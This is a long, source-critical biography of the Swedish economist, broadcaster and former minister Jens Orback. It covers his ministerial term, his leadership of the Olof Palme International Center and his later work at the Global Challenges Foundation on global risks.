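# Jens Orback: from Swedish journalist and minister to the Global Challenges Foundation

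## Economist, reporter and television presenter, to 2004

Jens Orback (born 1959) is a Swedish economist, broadcaster and politician. He worked in the Ministry of Finance in the late 1980s and in radio and television through the 1990s. He later joined Prime Minister Göran Persson's government as a member of the centre-left Social Democrats, who governed until October 2006. From 2008 to 2016 he headed the Olof Palme International Center (the Palme Center), the Swedish labour movement's organisation for international aid, democracy and peace work. He then ran the Global Challenges Foundation (GCF), a Stockholm foundation that the investor László Szombatfalvy set up in 2012 to improve how the world handles its largest risks.

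Readers who follow AI risk will most likely come across his name through that foundation, which publishes an annual report on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers five: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. In *Forward*, the preface to that edition, Orback puts the military use of AI among the man-made risks that countries cannot deal with one at a time. He signed the preface as the foundation's strategic advisor and had earlier been its executive director. The risk discussed is from AI in weapons and command, a much narrower subject than what most AI safety researchers work on.

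He came to all this late, and from outside the field. His main posts were these:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1985–86 | Macroeconomic analyst, PK Bank |
| 1986–90 | Official in the international department, Ministry of Finance |
| 1990–91 | Reporter, Swedish public radio |
| 1991–95 | Presenter, current affairs department, Sveriges Television (SVT) |
| 1995–2004 | Head of the media company Ordriket, and presenter for SVT |
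| 2002–04 | Chair of a Stockholm district council |
| 2004–06 | Cabinet minister |
| 2008–16 | Secretary-general, Palme Center |
| From 2018 | Executive director, GCF |
| By 2025 | Strategic advisor, GCF |

The main source for the years before 2004 is the Olof Palme International Center's *Curriculum Vitae* for Orback, which dates from his time as the organisation's secretary-general. As a CV, it is his own account of his career. It gives years but no months, and it contains at least one error, placing Pristina, the capital of Kosovo, in Albania. Orback probably did hold the posts it lists, since a false job title is easy to expose and the short biography on the Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* page matches the CV in outline. It is harder to judge how much influence he had in each post.

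### Economics and the Ministry of Finance

Orback's first listed job was at NK Account in 1979–80, where he dealt with information and credit assessments. He then spent a year studying English, speech and international relations at two American colleges, Mt. San Antonio College in California and Seattle Central College.

Orback studied at Stockholm University from 1981 to 1985. His CV lists a bachelor's in political science with a major in economics, while the Global Challenges Foundation lists a bachelor's in economics. These are probably two descriptions of one degree. He was president of the economics students' association in 1982 and of the political science students' association in 1983. In 1984 he did a short field study in Tanzania on a scholarship from Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency.

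In 1985 he taught macroeconomics at the university and joined the economics department of PK Bank, a forerunner of Nordea, as a macroeconomic analyst. He stayed at the bank for about a year.

Orback's job at the Ministry of Finance lasted longer, from 1986 to 1990, and was more relevant to his later work. He worked in the international department, and in the Olof Palme International Center's CV he describes himself as head coordinator of Swedish standpoints in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that have trouble paying their foreign bills, and the World Bank, which lends for development. Sweden shares a seat on each board with its Nordic neighbours, so Swedish officials have to agree on a position at home before settling a common one with the other countries. Orback was also the contact person between the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry for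 Foreign Affairs, and he wrote macroeconomic analyses and international speeches for the minister.

"Head coordinator" is Orback's own phrase, and it may overstate his role. He was about 27 when he started, and his title was senior administrative officer and head of section, a civil service rank. Someone at that rank prepares the country's position and gets other officials to agree to it, but ministers make the decisions. Still, the job gave him four years of close acquaintance with how governments bargain inside international institutions, a subject he returned to at the GCF almost three decades later.

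### Radio, SVT and Ordriket

In 1990 Orback left the ministry to become a reporter in the current affairs department of P1, the speech channel of the public-service radio company Sveriges Radio. In 1991 he moved to its television counterpart, Sveriges Television (SVT), where he was a presenter in the current affairs department until 1995.

It is unclear what Orback presented. He names no programmes or stories in his CV, and the foundation's biography describes him only as an anchor on Swedish Television. The best clue is that he worked in the current affairs department, which covers politics and society. Given his background in economics, he may also have covered economic stories.

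The Palme Center's book about its first forty years (Palmecentret, 2018) includes a chapter by Orback on his time in charge. In it, he traces his wish for a short motto for the organisation to his years as a television journalist, when the programme ideas that the editorial team could put briefly and simply were often the ones that "flew". The anecdote is slight, but it suggests that he mostly learned from television how to get a message across, a skill he was still using in a quite different job.

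Lönnroth (2005), in *Swedish media monitor gender balance*, recalls working with Orback at the beginning of the 1990s and finding him "a very sensitive and democratically minded person". Ami Lönnroth had started in journalism in 1962, so she had many people to compare him with. But she does not mention where they worked together, and she was writing in his defence when feminist academics were attacking him as the new equality minister. Her friendly recollection is evidence of his manner with colleagues more than of his journalism.

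From 1995 to 2004 Orback ran his own media company, Ordriket, whose name means roughly "the realm of words". His CV at the Olof Palme International Center lists his roles at the company as chief executive, producer and moderator. His clients included the World Health Organization, the Council of Europe, the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson and the investment company Investor. The same CV entry also lists him as an anchorman for Swedish Television during those years.

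The phrase "journalist at SVT" in short biographies of Orback covers two arrangements. He belonged to an SVT department from 1991 to 1995, and was then a businessman who presented for SVT alongside other work. The two periods add up to thirteen years, but he probably spent less time than that at the broadcaster. Orback does not say when between 1995 and 2004 he did the later SVT work, so it could have been a regular slot or a handful of programmes. It probably ended before 2004, because he took a party-political post in Stockholm in 2002, and a public broadcaster with a duty of impartiality would have had trouble keeping a serving politician on as a presenter.

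### Two delegations on men and equality

While he was still at SVT, Orback began to do some work for the government on the side, as a member of what he calls its "Fathers' Delegation" in 1993–94 and of its Gender Equality Delegation in 1995–96. A delegation in this sense is a group that a government or ministry appoints, usually part-time, to look into a question or give advice.

Sweden had been debating sex roles for a generation by then. Lönnroth dates the first signs of public debate to 1962 and estimates that it took at least ten years to reach the mainstream media. Orback was interested in the men's side of the debate. According to her, as minister in 2004–05 he made a political point of men's importance as role models, especially for their sons. His seat on the Fathers' Delegation shows that he had taken up the subject at least a decade earlier, mostly under a centre-right government.

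Neither seat is well documented. Regeringen's *Kommittéberättelse 1996* (1996), the Swedish government's yearly account to parliament of the committees it has set up, covers 1995 and has an index of committee members running to some thirty pages. Orback is not in it. This does little to undermine his claim to a seat on the Gender Equality Delegation, because the government put smaller and short-lived bodies, including councils, delegations and working groups, in a separate appendix, and a member of a minor delegation could easily be missing from the index. But his CV is the only evidence for that seat and for the one on the Fathers' Delegation. It is not known what either group recommended or what Orback contributed.

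### A Stockholm district council

Orback had been active locally in the Social Democrats' youth league, which is presumably why the Global Challenges Foundation describes him as having "re-entered" politics after television. He had worked at the Ministry of Finance as a civil servant. In 2002 he took his first significant political office, as chair of the district council for Maria-Gamla stan, an area of central Stockholm made up of the Old Town and part of the island of Södermalm.

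Stockholm's district councils run local services such as preschools and care for the elderly. The city council appoints their members in line with the strength of the parties. According to the Olof Palme International Center's CV of Orback, his district had 62,000 inhabitants, a budget of 200 million US dollars and 1,800 employees during his time there. That is a little over 3,200 dollars a year per resident and about one employee for every 34 residents.

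The district was a big operation by the standards of Orback's career. The Palme Center, which he later led for eight years, had 45 employees and a budget of 20 million dollars, according to the same CV. The district had ten times the money and forty times the staff. The comparison slightly overstates his role there, because a council chair leads the politicians who set priorities and divide up the budget, while a salaried director, as Orback was at the Palme Center, manages the staff. Even so, the council gave him political responsibility for services that people used every day, which neither the ministry nor television had done.

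He also had several unpaid or part-time commitments in these years. From 2000 to 2004 he was on the board of AIK, one of Sweden's largest sports clubs, with 20,000 members. From 2002 to 2004 he sat on the national board of an animal rights association with 45,000 members and on the board of the JUHA Trust, a foundation that builds girls' schools in Tanzania, where he had done his field study as a student. He was also a captain in the military reserve, where he served as an officer from 1984 to 2007.

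Orback left the district council for the cabinet in the autumn of 2004. The *Jens Orback (SocDem)* page on the website of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, lists him as a minister from 30 September 2002, which would mean he was in the government for nearly all of his time on the council. That date is almost certainly wrong. The minutes of the Riksdag (2004) for 26 October 2004 reproduce a letter, signed four days earlier, in which Prime Minister Göran Persson appoints Orback a minister from 1 November 2004.

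## Minister for democracy, integration and gender equality, 2004–2006

### The post and its dates

Orback took office on 1 November 2004, the date set in Persson's letter. The Riksdag's *Granskning av statsrådens tjänsteutövning och regeringsärendenas handläggning* (2004), a review of the government's work by parliament's constitution committee, confirms the date. Some lists of Swedish ministers start his term on 21 October, when Persson presented his new ministers at a press conference. Orback left on 6 October 2006, after a little over 23 months as a minister, because the Social Democrats had lost that autumn's election.

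Persson was choosing a team to fight that election. According to *Persson picks election team* in The Local, an English-language news site covering Sweden, Orback was one of three newcomers and took over equality and integration from Mona Sahlin, who moved to a new ministry. He was 45 and left a post he had only just taken up as Stockholm's commissioner for culture. The article also mentions that he had presented the social affairs television show *Striptease*, which his CV omits. Sahlin welcomed him warmly but said she did not intend to give up equality issues herself. All three newcomers were men, though Persson pointed out that the cabinet still had eleven men and eleven women.

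Orback was a minister at the Ministry of Justice but not its head. The Government Offices of Sweden's *Swedish Government Offices Yearbook 2004* (2005) explains that a Swedish ministry could have up to three ministers, only one of them its head, and that each minister had a personal staff of political appointees. Orback was responsible for democracy, integration, national minorities, metropolitan affairs (mainly the poorer suburbs of the big cities) and gender equality. Under Sahlin, the job had also included overseeing the Integration Board and the ombudsmen against ethnic discrimination and against discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. Orback probably inherited these duties.

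In 2004 gender equality belonged to the Ministry of Industry. The government did not reorganise its ministries until 1 January 2005, so for Orback's first two months some of the officials working on his subjects were probably in another ministry. Swedish cabinets also make decisions jointly, which makes it hard to credit or blame a single minister for a bill.

### The dispute over his appointment

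Sixteen feminist academics attacked the appointment in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter on 30 October 2004. In the passage Lönnroth quotes, they called it "a blow to feminism" and wrote that Orback had fought against feminism and put men's rights first. He did not start as minister until two days later, so they can only have been judging his past.

The quoted lines give no examples. Lönnroth connects the anger with Orback's view that it was unfair to hold men collectively guilty for the abuse of women. Orback had taken an interest in the men's side of equality. He sat on the government's Fathers' Delegation in the 1990s and would later chair a crisis centre for men. But his interest in men's lives is not evidence that he was hostile to feminism.

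In an interview that Lönnroth also quotes, Orback replied that people had once called women too irrational for public office and that some now spoke of all men as potential rapists, which he argued would bring nobody closer to equality. He preferred to speak of "collective responsibility", which means that men should help put things right whether or not they have done anything wrong themselves. Collective guilt would make every man answerable for what some men have done.

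In November 2004 he conceded to another newspaper, Svenska Dagbladet, that men as a group had long held the power in public life and had taken very little responsibility for children and housework. Many feminists would have described the problem in much the same way, but he rejected the blame. A critic could still reply that responsibility without blame requires very little of men, and that he should be judged by his policies.

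Lönnroth, who had worked with Orback in the early 1990s, wondered whether people simply objected to a man holding the post. That may have been true of some critics, but the academics' quoted complaint was about his views.

Another criticism, from the centre-right opposition, concerned his competence. In a parliamentary debate on segregation on 28 January 2005, Mauricio Rojas of the Liberals said that he liked Orback as a person and as a journalist, but blamed Persson for giving such difficult questions to someone who admitted that he did not know much about them and was trying to learn on the job (Riksdag 2005). This complaint was better founded, because although Orback had chaired a district council, none of his earlier posts had dealt mainly with integration.

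### First answers in parliament

An interpellation is a formal question from a member of the Riksdag to a minister that leads to a short debate. The Riksdag lists ten interpellations from Orback's first eleven weeks in office that he was to answer, on subjects including local referendums, support for women's organisations and conditions in Stockholm's outer suburbs. One, on the causes of segregation, was originally addressed to Persson.

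On 22 November 2004, three weeks into the job, Orback answered several questions in one sitting, and the minutes of the Riksdag (2004) are the best early evidence of his views on feminism. He told Ulla Hoffmann of the Left Party that every policy area should include a feminist analysis, and promised to push the other ministers hard. He traced men's violence against women to what Swedish politicians called the gender power order, the idea that society places men as a group above women as a group. His words make it unlikely that he was fighting feminism, but they were also the government's established position, and ministers in these debates read out prepared answers before the free exchange begins. The debate is therefore good evidence of what he was willing to defend, but weaker evidence of what he privately believed.

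Britt-Marie Danestig of the Left Party wanted long-term support for courses in feminist self-defence, which teach girls to set limits with words and body language as well as to fight back. The government had already set aside 5 million kronor for work on girls' self-confidence, including self-defence training. Orback cited a University of Gothenburg evaluation in which projects for girls alone had done worst, those for girls and boys together better, and those aimed at schools and their head teachers best. He concluded that his priority should be the underlying structures, and that courses were mainly a matter for the municipalities.

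Danestig objected that the projects had started only in 2002, too recently to judge whether they had changed how girls saw themselves. She added, from her own teaching, that girls benefit from talking among themselves before they join boys in a group, since they often go quiet in mixed groups. Her point about timing was good, and Orback was still waiting for a second evaluation from Umeå University.

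The exchange with Hoffmann was mostly about so-called honour-related violence, in which relatives punish a woman or girl for damaging the family's reputation. Hoffmann doubted that it differed much from other male violence. Orback agreed that both were patriarchal, but said honour-related violence was distinct because people close to the perpetrator encourage it and regard it as justified. Hoffmann replied that some men born in Sweden also think it manly to beat women, and that their neighbours look away. Orback did not want to single out immigrants, and said eight in ten men who abuse women were born in Sweden. He still thought it necessary to name the problem, because silence helped the perpetrator more than the victim. The government had allotted 120 million kronor for 2004–2007 to the county administrative boards, partly for sheltered housing.

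Hoffmann also asked about the two-year rule in immigration law. Under this rule, a foreign woman who had moved to Sweden to live with a partner risked having to leave the country if she reported him for violence within two years. The migration minister, Barbro Holmberg, was responsible for the rule, and Orback promised only to discuss it with her. His post had a basic weakness, because equality policy was supposed to cover every ministry but he had no power over the ministers who ran them.

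His interest in men as role models came up when Veronica Palm, a fellow Social Democrat, complained about the toys and clothes that companies sold to small children. He agreed that the industry was not good at regulating itself, but thought legislation would be very difficult. He preferred to start with preschools and with fathers taking an equal share of parenting. He said a boy could go through fifteen years of childcare and school without meeting a man who looked after children. This hardly seems a threat to feminism, since more men in preschools would have suited most of his critics.

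The sitting ended with a question on national minorities, one of his less noticed duties. Elina Linna wanted to enlarge the area where Sweden Finns could use Finnish with public authorities. An inquiry was already examining whether to extend that right to the region around Stockholm and Lake Mälaren.

### The segregation debate of January 2005

Orback opened the special debate on segregation on 28 January 2005 with employment figures. In 2002, he said, just over 350,000 people lived in areas where fewer than 60 per cent had work, and 174,000 lived in areas where fewer than half did. He chose employment because he saw earning one's own living as a foundation of belonging to society, as it had been in the struggle for gender equality.

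Turning to the majority population, he asked members to imagine losing a job offer because their name sounded unfamiliar. He also suggested that the suburbs people called segregated were the least segregated places in Sweden, because they had fifty or a hundred nationalities where other places had one or two. This was a fair point about ethnic mixing, but it did not address the fact, shown by his own figures, that so many of the residents had no work.

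His remedies were fairly modest:

- more money for the ombudsman against ethnic discrimination and for local anti-discrimination offices
- support for anti-discrimination clauses in public contracts
- practical tests to measure how much discrimination there was
- from 1 February, trial placements for people with little or no experience of the Swedish labour market
- from the same day, workplace assessment of the skills of people who had trained abroad

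He also announced a bill for the following spring to get new arrivals into education and work faster, with individual action plans.

The argument that followed was largely about the government's metropolitan programme, which had paid for projects in poor suburbs. Orback claimed it had helped break downward spirals in employment and voter turnout, and that the government could now turn its lessons into national policy. Tobias Billström of the Moderates, the largest centre-right party, answered that none of the projects had had a lasting effect on getting people into real jobs. He put the employment rate among foreign-born people in Malmö at 41 per cent. Orback listed successes, including language preschools in northern Botkyrka that had become part of the regular service, and objected to Billström's use of the word "ghettos" for places whose residents did not call them that.

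Billström made the stronger case. Several of Orback's examples may have been good projects, but a youth centre or a preschool is not evidence that more adults found work. Stefan Attefall of the Christian Democrats cited a European study of two Stockholm suburbs, Tensta and Husby, which found that programmes with a mainly social focus had not produced the desired results there. Rojas pointed to the budget, which cut funding for the metropolitan programme from 401.7 million kronor in 2004 to nothing in each of the next three years. Any government effort to spread the programme's lessons across the country would therefore have to do without that funding.

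Billström, for the opposition, proposed tax relief on household services. He said a similar scheme in Finland, which let households deduct 60 per cent of cleaning costs, had created about 50,000 lasting jobs. Camilla Sköld Jansson of the Left Party disputed the Finnish results in a debate four months later.

The sharpest clash was over ethnic registration, meaning official records of people's ethnic background. Orback had discussed the idea in an article in that morning's Dagens Nyheter, and Rojas took it as a sign that the government was thinking about quotas, which would need such records. Orback said that he and the government were very sceptical, even about voluntary registration, which he thought could be insulting and threatening. He said the subject had come up because a member of Rojas's own party, Ana Maria Narti, had argued for a voluntary version, and because an independent inquiry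 was looking at countries that used one. Rojas objected that the Liberals rejected the idea outright, while Orback was only sceptical and had sounded different in the newspaper.

Orback probably had no plan for registration. The new minister seems to have been thinking aloud about a subject that required careful wording, which was close to what Rojas had accused him of.

### Discrimination law and the 2006 conference

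The main equality bill of his first year widened protection against sex discrimination. A European directive required the government to legislate but let it choose how. The most disputed part, section 9, banned sex discrimination in the supply of goods, services and housing. The minutes of the Riksdag (2005) for 31 May record that all four centre-right parties wanted to reject the section as drafted.

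Their favourite example was the cheaper night-time taxi fare that some companies offered women so they could get home safely. The opposition said the bill would make such fares illegal. Attefall found it absurd to ban them while putting off the question of insurance, where women paid higher premiums to provide for their old age. Sköld Jansson replied that a company could keep the fare if it showed that the purpose was protection and not profit. The Moderates objected more broadly that there should be a single law against all kinds of discrimination and one authority in place of four ombudsmen.

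The bill fell within Orback's portfolio, but little of it can be confidently attributed to him, given the directive and the cabinet's joint responsibility.

The quarrel over collective guilt resumed in the same debate. A television documentary had just shown people in Roks, an organisation of women's shelters, expressing extreme views, including that men are animals. The Moderates' speaker called it degrading to describe all men as potential rapists, and Orback had said nearly the same the previous autumn. By then, however, his party was defending a committee text that made the gender power order the starting point for equality policy, while the opposition proposed softer wording. The academics had feared that Orback would pull the government away from feminism, but on this evidence the government kept its position.

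His effect on work against ethnic discrimination is harder to judge. During his term, Masoud Kamali led a government inquiry into structural discrimination, which arises from the ordinary rules and habits of institutions even when nobody intends it. Timbro, a free-market think tank, has claimed that Kamali's influence fell under Orback. The January debate slightly supports this claim. Yvonne Ruwaida of the Greens urged every party to admit that discrimination was structural, while Orback's own examples were of individual applicants turned away for their name or skin colour. But he was making a short opening speech, and Timbro politically opposed the Social Democrats, so the claim remains unproven.

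In 2006 the government followed the discrimination law with a broader gender equality bill. Orback also chaired a European ministerial conference on gender equality that year.

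## A wartime book and the Olof Palme International Center, 2006–2016

### Between two jobs

Orback lost his ministerial post in October 2006 and seems to have spent part of the next year writing. His CV from the Olof Palme International Center lists no job between the government and 2008, but it lists two books under 2007. He describes *Medan segern firades* ("While the victory was celebrated"), published by Natur & Kultur, as a documentary biography about the last years of the Second World War from a German perspective. The title presumably refers to people on the losing side. The other book, *Pip Oskars resa* ("Pip Oskar's journey"), is for children.

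It is unclear how Swedish critics received the wartime book. The CV also lists a German publisher, Herder, and a German title, *Du musst mir sagen, was ich fürchte* ("You must tell me what I fear"), which is the best sign of the book's reception. German readers already had many books about the end of the war, so Herder presumably thought this one added something.

In his chapter of the Palme Center's anniversary book, *40 år av Solidaritet* (edited by Bengtsson and Andersson Alphonse, 2018), Orback recalls a journey in the spring of 2008, some time before he joined the centre. A student Social Democrat invited him to Burma, and the centre paid for the trip. In Mae Sot, a Thai border town full of Burmese exiles, they slept for a couple of nights on the office floor of a small social democratic party, the DPNS. Its leaders had each spent more than fifteen years in prison or exile.

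The exiles were arguing about how to respond to a referendum on a new constitution. The draft gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three quarters of the votes for any amendment, so the army could block changes. Orback then flew to Rangoon on a tourist visa to meet monks, journalists and dissidents, and was there when a cyclone killed about 140,000 people. He left a few days later on one of the first planes out.

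His predecessor, Viola Furubjelke, writes in the same anthology about a conference on 11 June 2008 as if she were still in charge. By Christmas that year Orback was raising money for Gaza in the centre's name, so he probably took over in the second half of 2008.

### The centre and its secretary-general

The Palme Center dates from 1992, when the labour movement merged its international centre, founded in 1978, with a peace organisation. Its members are organisations, including the Social Democratic party, the trade union confederation LO, individual unions and the workers' educational association ABF. The Center had 26 members in 2011, according to *Evaluation of Olof Palme International Center* (Schmidt and Alffram, 2011), a review that the aid agency Sida commissioned from a consulting firm.

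Much of the centre's work is passing on public money. Sida has long-term agreements with a small number of Swedish organisations (15 at the time of the review), which apply for grants on behalf of their members. If a local branch of ABF wants to help a women's group in the West Bank, for example, the centre includes the project in its application, passes on the grant and checks the reports. It also runs its own projects.

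The secretary-general manages the staff and answers to a board on which the member organisations have a say, so Orback could propose and persuade but could not commit the movement. Lena Hjelm-Wallén, a former foreign minister, was chair for most of his time, and Wanja Lundby-Wedin, a former leading figure in LO, took over in 2013. When the organisers of Ship to Gaza, a flotilla carrying supplies to the blockaded territory, invited the centre to join them, Orback had doubts about some of the other groups taking part and put the question to the board. The unions disagreed, and each member organisation followed its own conviction. The Christian Social Democrats sailed with the flotilla, but the centre did not take part.

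According to Orback's CV, the centre had 45 employees and 20 million dollars, and supported activities in 60 countries. Orback counts six branch offices but lists seven cities: Yangon, Ramallah, Johannesburg, Istanbul, Sarajevo, Belgrade and Pristina. He may have added a city without updating the total, or one of the seven may have had staff but no full office.

From 2009 he also chaired a crisis centre that gave professional support and treatment to men in crisis and men who used violence. This work fits the idea of collective responsibility he had defended as minister. How much he did as chair is not known.

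### Better and worse

Orback called his chapter "The world has become better and worse". The centre's statutes required him to work in the spirit of Olof Palme, the prime minister murdered in 1986, and the chapter starts with him wondering how anyone could do that in a different world.

Palme conducted his foreign policy during the Cold War and the end of the colonial empires, when the main cause was a country's right to govern itself. Orback thinks that cause has become more complicated. Most armed conflicts now take place inside countries, and governments commit most human rights abuses against their own citizens, protected by national sovereignty. An organisation that once supported peoples under foreign rule therefore had to spend more of its effort supporting citizens against their own governments.

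The improvement he has in mind is mainly a fall in poverty. In 1992, he writes, at least half of humanity was poor and lived in poor countries. That share has since halved, and most people still in poverty live in middle-income countries, where average income has risen but many people have remained poor. He does not specify a poverty line, and the 1992 share depends heavily on which one is used. But his conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. If the poor no longer live mainly in poor countries, aid agencies cannot find them by looking at national averages.

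In a 2018 publication, Orback argued that the ability to act together has got worse. Economies have become more dependent on one another, but shared political institutions have not kept up, except in the European Union. Species are dying out faster and the climate is warming, yet humanity finds it hard to take long-term decisions. Orback joined the GCF that same year, and the foundation exists to work on a problem close to this one.

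His answer at the Palme Center was to organise. He adapted the centre's motto from his old ministry's main goal for gender equality, which was that women and men should have the same power to shape society and their own lives. The motto became to give people power to shape their societies and thereby their lives, to which a colleague added "by joining together". Orback bases this on what he calls an amateur's reading of Machiavelli, in which the strongest will always decide, but strength can come from numbers, and in a democracy the many are the strongest.

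Orback still had to decide whom to help. He considered working only with partners who met every human rights standard. Hjelm-Wallén replied that they could then perhaps work in Norway, but not for long even there. He settled for judging which direction a partner was moving in. He took another test from a man at the front of a queue outside a polling station in East London, South Africa. The man disliked Jacob Zuma, the ANC's candidate for president, but would vote for the party as long as it was stronger than its leader.

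Several liberation movements that were old friends of the centre had won power and then refused to risk losing it. Orback names Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua. The centre built a programme called From Bullets to Ballots, where such movements could meet one another and newer parties. At one meeting, the Palestinian movement Fatah repeated that it could not hold a party congress under occupation. The ANC's international secretary asked whether Palestine had any gravel pitches, because a gravel pitch was enough for a congress. Fatah later held one. Orback credits pressure from inside and outside the movement, which is a more plausible explanation than the remark.

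### The Syrian opposition in Stockholm

The best-documented event of his time at the centre is a conference of the Syrian opposition in October 2011, seven months into the uprising against Bashar al-Assad. The idea came from an ABF official in Gothenburg and his friends. In a statement in Al Arabiya's *Syrian opposition meet in Stockholm to plan strategy against Assad government*, Orback said members of the opposition had asked the centre to help bring their factions together. About 90 people came, including Burhan Ghalioun, leader of the new Syrian National Council.

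Choosing the guests was the hard part, because nobody could say who had the right to speak for Syria. The centre set up a reference group to handle suggestions and complaints, and invited people from different parties, ethnic groups, regions and professions.

After the weekend, Orback told reporters that all the opposition leaders agreed the regime "must be toppled". Naharnet's *Syria Opposition Demands Foreign Observers, not Intervention* (2011) also reports a demand for international observers, a promise of legally binding protection for minorities once a new government was in place, and near-consensus against foreign military intervention. In his chapter, Orback also remembers agreement on free and fair elections and a feeling that the council could become a real force.

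It did not last. By the second meeting a rival umbrella group, the Syrian National Coalition, had formed, and several Kurdish groups would take part only if the others guaranteed them some form of autonomy after Assad. Others replied that only the Syrian people could decide that, democratically. The centre had meanwhile helped to publish *Divided They Stand* (Lund, 2012), a guide to the factions.

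Orback and his colleagues noticed that the women they had deliberately invited were being sidelined. Other organisations were also trying to unite the opposition, so the centre decided to focus on women's role in the peace talks. After meetings in Stockholm and Cairo, participants founded the Syrian Women's Network. They had to decide how much say an exiled blogger should have compared with an organisation representing thousands of women inside Syria. When Orback wrote, the network was headquartered in Gaziantep, Turkey, and mediators regularly invited its members to the talks in Geneva.

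An invitation to talks was modest compared with the hopes of 2011, and the talks had not ended the war. But the centre gave up a task at which it was failing and so achieved a permanent organisation, which the larger conferences had not.

### Mediation in Iraqi Kurdistan

In the autumn of 2015 the centre took on a dispute in the self-governing Kurdish region of northern Iraq. The leading party, the KDP, had shut the speaker out of the region's parliament. Another large party, the PUK, asked the centre to mediate.

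The PUK was the centre's partner and a fellow social democratic party, so the centre was hardly neutral. Knowing this, Orback waited for a clear yes from the KDP's international secretary, brought in the peace researcher Isak Svensson of Uppsala University, and invited the Liberal politician Fredrik Malm to balance the delegation. After several preparatory meetings in Stockholm with the three largest parties, the group flew to Erbil and drove on to Sulaymaniyah, meeting every party in the parliament.

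The parties sent one another proposals and apologies through the Swedes and decided to meet, but the deadlock remained. American and German officials favoured internal democracy in principle, but would not push for it because they needed Kurdish troops to fight the Islamic State. Orback attributes the deadlock to the KDP and President Masoud Barzani's family, who held the power and so had little reason to settle.

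Something similar had happened in Thailand, where the centre worked with the foundation of Martti Ahtisaari, the former Finnish president, to reconcile two political camps, the red shirts and the yellow shirts. The camps could not agree on rules for settling their conflicts, and the army took over. These failures fit poorly with Orback's faith in organising. Organising can make the weak stronger over many years, but a mediator arrives in the middle of a crisis, when the balance of power is already set. He is frank about this, which makes his chapter more useful than most anniversary essays.

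### Soap, unions and slow results

Orback writes more favorably about the smaller projects. In Doma, a village in the West Bank, two women from LO on the island of Gotland helped local women study their human rights and a little English. The men were suspicious and wanted to attend every meeting. To appease them and raise money, the women started a cooperative that made soap and ointment from olive oil and goat's milk. A year later the men sent one observer, and by Orback's last visit they sent nobody, because their wives had begun to earn money. He writes that no woman in the village had previously earned her own money in living memory, and that the idea spread to other villages.

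Orback uses the Philippines as an example of what patience can do on a larger scale. Swedish unions and ABF supported a workers' education association there, which led to a union federation and then to a political party, Akbayan. One of its candidates, Risa Hontiveros, won nearly 16 million votes and a seat in the senate. This took almost twenty years, so much of it happened before Orback arrived at the Palme Center, and Filipino organisers did most of the work.

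Sida wanted to know whether such stories were typical. Schmidt and Alffram read project reports and visited Bosnia and the Philippines in August 2011, about three years into Orback's tenure, to assess the projects that the centre ran through its member organisations. These projects made up roughly 40 per cent of a civil society portfolio of about 50 million kronor a year.

The evaluators found that the member organisations were especially good at passing on skills and experience. A project could report how many people it had trained, but the centre did not systematically report whether the training had led to results such as more women in local politics. This made it difficult to judge whether the money was well spent. The evaluators also found that the centre's costs for passing on grants were high compared with those of similar organisations. They recommended larger and better coordinated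 projects, with the Swedish members acting more as technical advisers, and noted that the centre had already begun to improve.

This is the most serious criticism of the centre's work under Orback, and it applies to his own examples. A visitor's impressions of Doma from a few trips cannot show how many villages followed or what would have happened without the Swedes. Orback does not mention the evaluation by name, but he writes that a new head of finance put the accounts in order and built up the centre's own capital, and that the staff decided that not all their troubles were Sida's fault. Lundby-Wedin, interviewed for the anthology, recalls that the centre had grown quickly and had to adapt to much stricter reporting rules, which she thinks it did well. Orback accepted the rules but worried that his colleagues might turn into aid professionals and lose touch with the movement.

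### Criticism over the Middle East, and departure

Political criticism of the centre mostly concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and some of it predated Orback. At the June 2008 conference, a speaker close to Hamas argued that an occupied people may choose its own weapons. Svenska Dagbladet's editorial page accused the centre of romanticising explosives. Furubjelke rejected the speaker's view and admitted that the centre might not have invited him if it had known what he would say.

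Orback was cautious about Ship to Gaza, but he called Israel's bombing of Gaza at Christmas 2008 out of proportion to the rockets that had provoked it. The centre raised money for traumatised children there, and a man who worked on the project died in the bombing. It also campaigned for labels on goods from occupied land. Orback and the centre's chairs said publicly that it was hard to buy Israeli goods at all until such labelling worked.

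Orback thought the centre could be blunter than a Social Democratic government, which had more interests to weigh. The centre therefore pushed for Sweden to recognise Palestine, criticised Swedish arms exports to countries that violate human rights, and worked for a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons.

Orback left in 2016, though the month is uncertain. Anna Sundström, who had been his head of operations, became secretary-general on 13 February 2017, according to the Olof Palme International Center's *Anna Sundström* page. The post therefore had no permanent holder for at least six weeks.

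## The Global Challenges Foundation, from 2018

### An investor's money and a prize for ideas

The foundation Orback joined was created by László Szombatfalvy, who was born in Budapest in 1927. Szombatfalvy began studying law, switched to art because it was politically safer, and became a professional illusionist. He fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising, and made a fortune on the stock market. In 2009 he set out his ideas in a book, *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*. Three years later he gave 500 million kronor to create the foundation, according to its *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He died in 2022, while Orback was running the foundation.

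Szombatfalvy thought the biggest threats to humanity came from the world's inability to deal with them. On this view, vaccines and clean energy are useful, but the main thing to fix is how countries make decisions together.

In November 2016 the foundation launched the New Shape Prize, a competition to find better ways of making those decisions. The Global Challenges Foundation (2016) advertised 5 million dollars for new models of global cooperation. By September 2017 the competition had received 2,702 entries from 122 countries. According to the International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*, regional panels read all of them, a global panel chose about a hundred semi-finalists, and 14 finalists presented their ideas to a jury in Stockholm in May 2018. Orback chaired the regional panel for western Europe.

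On 29 May 2018 the foundation gave three entries 600,000 dollars each. One was a plan to reform the UN Charter. Another, by Natalie Samarasinghe of the United Nations Association in Britain, proposed a partnership to help the UN "do itself out of a job". The third, by the entrepreneur Soushiant Zanganehpour, proposed using AI to support bottom-up deliberation. The foundation thus rewarded a proposal to use AI in global governance some years before Orback wrote about AI as a danger. The International Environment Forum, to which two of the Charter plan's three authors belong, reports that the plan came first, but the equal awards suggest there was no first place.

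The awards came to well under half of the 5 million advertised. The foundation may have intended to spend some of the rest on developing the ideas, since it planned to support working groups and present the most promising models at the Paris Peace Forum that November.

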